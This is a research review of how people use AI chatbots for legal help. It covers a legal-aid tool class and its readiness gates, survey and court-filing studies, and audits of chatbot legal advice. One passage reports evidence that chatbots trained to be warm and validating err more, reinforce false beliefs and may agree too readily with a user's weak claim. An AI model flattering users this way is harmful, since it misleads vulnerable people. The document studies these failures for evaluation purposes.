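The Lab's class now has to make a similar decision about its own tools. From January to June 2026, five student teams worked with three legal aid organizations on tasks such as answering a housing hotline and finding defects in eviction notices. Hagan and Al Haider gave them five "gates" for deciding whether a tool was ready for a pilot:

1. Performance and accuracy: the team has checked the output against answers that experts reviewed, and knows the error rate.
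2. Usability and equity: the intended users can complete the task, including people with different languages and levels of literacy.
3. Human oversight and safety: a person controls every decision that could harm someone.
4. Adoption: the organization has a named owner for the tool, a way to train staff, and a place for it in their work.
5. Sustainability: people who aren't engineers can update the legal content, and the organization has accounted for running costs.

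Hagan and Al Haider suggest that most organizations require the first three gates before trying a tool on real cases, and the other two before using it routinely. Testing the gates in order matters. One team that tested several at once found a faulty rule during usability testing and lost about two weeks repeating its accuracy tests.

In the spring, the teams ran two rounds of user testing. The hotline team started with invented callers, then had volunteers play them, then brought in the legal aid organization's own staff, and finally tried to make the system fail. The staff found serious faults that earlier tests had missed, including a failure in the Spanish-language version and a caller rejected too early.

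When two experienced reviewers labeled the same set of invented eviction notices, they disagreed with each other about as much as either disagreed with the AI model. Another group of experts might therefore have rated some of the answers in *Measuring What Matters* differently.

Another team found a new version of the omissions the students had seen in 2023. Its chatbot interviewed tenants with disabilities and drafted letters asking landlords for accommodations. In a long conversation, the model could lose track of an early request, such as permission for an emotional support animal, and produce a polished letter without it. The team solved this by storing the important facts separately as the tenant gave them and writing the letter from that record.

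The hardest case was a tool for tenants who had lost by default, were days from a lockout, and wanted a court to reopen their case. The team had planned for tenants to use it on their own. But in its tests, stressed users tended to trust polished output too much, and the team concluded that a frightened tenant could not check a sworn declaration for legal mistakes, so it redesigned the tool for trained staff. The team accepted "better than nothing" as a standard for judging a tool's impact, but not as a reason to release one without supervision.

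Some of the class's testers were educated people playing tenants in a calm classroom, like the 2023 participants who imagined an eviction. They understood the tool but still seemed ready to accept its output without checking it. Hagan and Al Haider warn that such tests can't predict what a person facing a real lockout will do. As of summer 2026, none of the five tools was ready for wide release.

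## How the findings compare with studies of real use

The Lab's participants imagined an eviction, so their interviews couldn't show what people do with a dispute of their own. In December 2025 and January 2026, the British legal charity JUSTICE and a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in the UK about real disputes. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 (16 percent) had used a chatbot for help with the dispute, and 77 shared their conversations.

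The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. People who rarely go online don't join such panels, so 16 percent may be too high for the population as a whole.

### One source of help among several

Only 6 percent of the chatbot users, about 14 people, had used nothing else. On average, chatbot users had used 3.7 sources of help, which may include the chatbot itself, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. This supports the students' finding that calling or writing to someone was the most popular next step, although the people interviewed were saying what they intended to do and these users were reporting what they had done.

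Hagan's 2024 article contains similar evidence. According to Sargeant's evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), 7 of Hagan's 15 participants treated the answer from Google's Bard as a starting point for research they would verify elsewhere. Another 4 wanted definitive answers, and 2 planned to use the text directly, for example by sending a screenshot to the landlord.

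Total dependence on a chatbot appears rare in the survey, but people who used other sources may still have relied on it too heavily. A user might have consulted another source before the chatbot and never compared the two. People with difficult disputes probably also look for more help of every kind.

Chatbot users were less likely than others to have consulted a solicitor (34 percent compared with 45 percent), but somewhat more likely to have gone to an advice charity or helpline. They were also younger, more often male and more often employed. The students' frequent AI users were also more often men. JUSTICE warns that the people with the greatest unmet need may therefore benefit least.

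### Real questions and a fictional one

The Lab's scenario had no lawyer in it and no letter to write, so some uses of chatbots were unlikely to come up. In the JUSTICE conversations, people often asked for help with drafting. One person, contacted by a bailiff about council tax, wanted a script for the phone call. Others used chatbots to check on their own lawyers. According to Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*, one user thought it "very unprofessional" that a solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps. Another asked whether a conveyancer, who handles property sales, should have requested mortgage funds without the client's consent.

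The students found that people asked short, generic questions. *LLMs & Legal Aid* found much the same in 3,847 real queries that 1,252 people sent to a Czech legal organization's GPT-4 tool in mid-2023. About 70 percent of the queries contained no facts about the user's situation, and some were a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce." That percentage is approximate because another AI model sorted the queries and nobody checked its labels. More than half the users sent only one query, probably in part because the tool answered each question separately and allowed no follow-up.

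Evidence from ordinary chatbots is less consistent with the students' account. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) studied 2,122 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Of these conversations, 972 sought legal guidance. The median conversation had two user messages, which is close to the Lab's average of 1.6 prompts. But the median message was 51 words long, enough to name a state, a date and what the landlord did. Long messages don't always contain useful facts, because they may be mostly pasted text. These users also asked about intellectual property more often than housing, so they probably differ from people who need legal aid.

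Short conversations therefore look like a general habit, but the Lab's fictional scenario may explain much of the vagueness in the questions. In the Czech study, a minority of users did describe their situation, and the researchers worried that some of them gave far more personal detail than a human lawyer would have needed.

### What sympathetic answers do

Many of the people who shared conversations with JUSTICE were frightened. One was about to go to court and wrote, "I'm scared about the process." Another feared losing a job and felt "lost and powerless." A few of the Lab's participants also wanted reassurance, but they were imagining an eviction, which is unlikely to produce the same fear.

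JUSTICE worries that people who seek comfort and legal help in the same conversation may get worse advice. It cites evidence that training chatbots to be warm and validating makes them more likely to err and to reinforce false beliefs. One user, for example, asked a chatbot whether it agreed that they might have a medical negligence claim. If the chatbot agreed too readily, the user could spend months on a hopeless case. The risk is plausible, but nobody has measured it in these conversations because JUSTICE has not yet studied the quality of the replies.

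Wang (2026), in *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure*, tested a different effect of warmth. Wang randomly assigned 360 people to read one of three replies to a fictional consumer dispute. The replies contained the same legal advice, but one was purely factual, one mildly empathetic and one highly empathetic. Participants then wrote what they would tell the assistant next.

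| What participants would add | Factual reply | Mildly empathetic | Highly empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary case facts (average number) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Unnecessary personal details (average number) | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Anything about family relationships | 4% | 14% | 30% |
| Anything about their finances | 5% | 18% | 28% |
| Anything about other people | 2% | 7% | 23% |

Wang also scored the unnecessary material, giving more weight to more sensitive details. The score averaged 1.0 after the factual reply and 6.1 after the highly empathetic one. The style of the reply explained about 49 percent of the variation in this score and 41 percent of the variation in people's stated willingness to overshare, which are very large effects for a change in tone.

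But the highly empathetic reply differed in more than tone. It included an invitation to "slowly tell me more background," which some people may simply have accepted. The dispute was also fictional, and participants were told to leave out real names and account details.

The result limits what the Lab's interviews can establish about privacy. People's caution may depend on how the chatbot replies as well as on their own attitudes, so those who held back from a 2023 chatbot might tell a warmer one much more. The result also qualifies the advice that chatbots should ask for missing information. A specific question such as "What date is on the notice?" gets a fact needed for the answer, while a general invitation to talk seems to bring in personal details that don't help.

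Participants also trusted the more empathetic replies more, although all three replies gave the same legal advice and participants rated them about equally professional. This is another reason to doubt that trust rose during the Lab's interviews because of the quality of the answers.

### Choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared chatbot advice with lawyers' advice in three experiments with 288 people in the UK. They collected 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, each with one answer from ChatGPT-4o and one from a lawyer. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on an answer.

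When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they rated ChatGPT's answers 7.2 on average and the lawyers' answers 6.7. In a second group, the difference was smaller, 7.1 to 6.8. When the answers were labeled, the ratings were 7.4 and 7.3, too close to count as a real difference. The labeled condition is closer to real life, because people who open ChatGPT know what they are using. Participants who saw the labels were about as willing to act on ChatGPT's advice as on a lawyer's, which seems more worrying than the small preference for ChatGPT in the unlabeled test.

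In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart. Given one text of each kind, they would have correctly identified which was which about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

The researchers did not assess whether the advice was correct, but one of their examples shows why correctness matters. A homeowner writes that the council has refused permission for a colored metal fence. ChatGPT suggests complying with the council and consulting a professional. The lawyer explains that a fence usually needs no permission if it meets height requirements, whatever its color or material, though there are exceptions such as conservation areas. Someone who read only ChatGPT's answer would have no reason to suspect that they might not need permission. The students had described the same difficulty with incomplete lists of tenants' rights.

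### What court filings can and cannot show

Court records cover far more people than any of these studies. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases in the United States, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases with a self-represented litigant stayed around 11 percent for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025.

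To look for AI directly, the researchers ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on a random sample of 200 complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged only 1 of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The share then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, so 18 percent is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. That share may well be higher, because the archive contains disproportionately few complaints from self-represented litigants.

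Litigants' success changed little. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, clear wins stayed below 1 percent. Clear losses fell from 19 to 13 percent, settlements rose from about 20 to 23 percent, and dismissals by a judge rose from about 60 to 63 percent.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes Shah and Levy for giving these modest improvements too little attention. It also argues that household debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain much of the increase in cases, which began in 2021 after a dip during the pandemic. But recovery from the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found that self-represented cases in 89 federal districts were 62 percent above their 2019 level by 2025, while cases with lawyers on both sides were 3 percent below theirs. Shah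 and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. The Georgetown critique also questions AI detectors in general, but only one of 800 older complaints was flagged, which is good evidence that false alarms were rare here.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports less encouraging outcomes. It compared complaints by self-represented plaintiffs that showed signs of AI drafting with those that did not. The complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, against 53.6 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. People with weaker cases may be more inclined to use AI, so the drafting may not have caused the higher dismissal rate. Still, the result fits the Lab's concern that people can mistake polished legal text for good legal help.

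These records support Hagan's expectation that many people would want to use AI for legal problems, but they provide little evidence about tenants like the one in the Lab's scenario. Eviction cases are normally heard in state courts, and the tenant is the defendant. Nearly all the growth that Shah and Levy found came from plaintiffs, who choose to sue, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

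Filings also can't show what anyone understood. One plaintiff may have checked every sentence of an AI-written complaint, while another may have filed one unread. A third may have learned a lot from a chatbot and then written the complaint without it, so a detector would find no AI-written text. A tenant who believed a wrong deadline and never responded would leave no document to examine.

### What has changed since the 2023 chatbots

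Lawyers tested similar tools around the time of the students' interviews. Sargeant describes a study by Ryan and Hardie, who put questions about English law to two versions of ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Bard. Only 13 percent of the first answers were correct. Another 42 percent were too generic to be useful, 25 percent were wrong in law, and 21 percent defaulted to the wrong country's law. These results support the students' account of frequent errors and omissions, but they don't show how often current chatbots make them. Even then, the paid version of ChatGPT did much better than the free tools.

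In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) also found that newer models gave more advice of the kind that courts reserve for lawyers and referred users to lawyers less often. They turned 65 court cases about people who had practiced law without a license into first-person accounts with follow-up requests, and gave these to 23 models from 2023 to 2026.

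Overall, 58 percent of the responses contained such advice. The researchers designed the requests to invite it, so the rate for ordinary questions could be quite different. They also reconstructed the past using downloadable models rather than the versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat that the Lab's participants tried.

In one of their examples, a worker asks whether shouting "I resign" during an argument counts as resigning. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer began with a disclaimer that it was not a lawyer and then gave general information. In 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro's answer began, "Assuming you're in California," although the worker hadn't named a state. The newer answer is more useful to a Californian, but a worker elsewhere has to notice the assumption and know that it matters.

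Four attorneys reviewed a sample of the conversations in their own fields. They were especially concerned that chatbots failed to ask for essential facts and sometimes asked for sensitive information they didn't need. In immigration cases, some of the resulting advice could have made people more visible to the officials trying to deport them.

Some of the Lab's findings have therefore held up better than others. Invented organizations, guesses about a user's race and missing links were faults of particular tools, so researchers would have to measure them again. Chatbots now commonly search the web and link to what they find, as Bing Chat already did in 2023. That should help them provide the feature participants rated most highly, a list of websites. But some participants wanted links so they could reach a person who could help, and fewer referrals to lawyers would make that harder.

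Omissions in a chatbot's answer are as hard for tenants to notice now as they were in 2023, and people might be less likely to check answers with fewer obvious mistakes. Whether a vague question gets clarified depends on both the user and the chatbot, and the attorneys' review suggests that current chatbots still often don't ask for the facts they need.

### What evaluations leave out

Few evaluations examine whether people understand the help they get. Sargeant's review identified 45 AI tools in use or development in the British justice system, and only a small minority had a published evaluation. Those evaluations mostly measured time saved or performance on narrow tasks, and seldom covered whether people understood the help or how they experienced the process. Sargeant found no study of how people in the UK were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases.

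The review also found no observational research on how people in the UK use general-purpose chatbots for legal help. JUSTICE published its study two months later and plans follow-up interviews to begin exploring whether people act on the answers and what happens to their disputes.

A chatbot's technical performance can differ widely from people's experience of using it. In an older project in Wales, a chatbot for children with legal problems scored 0.98 out of 1 on its best classification task. But when 14 people tried it, they rated how well it had understood them at only 5 out of 10 on average.

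More favorable results often rely on users' own reports. In surveys about JusticeBot, a tool for landlord and tenant disputes in Quebec, 63 percent of users felt they understood their situation better. To check this, researchers would need to ask users what they had to do next and by when.
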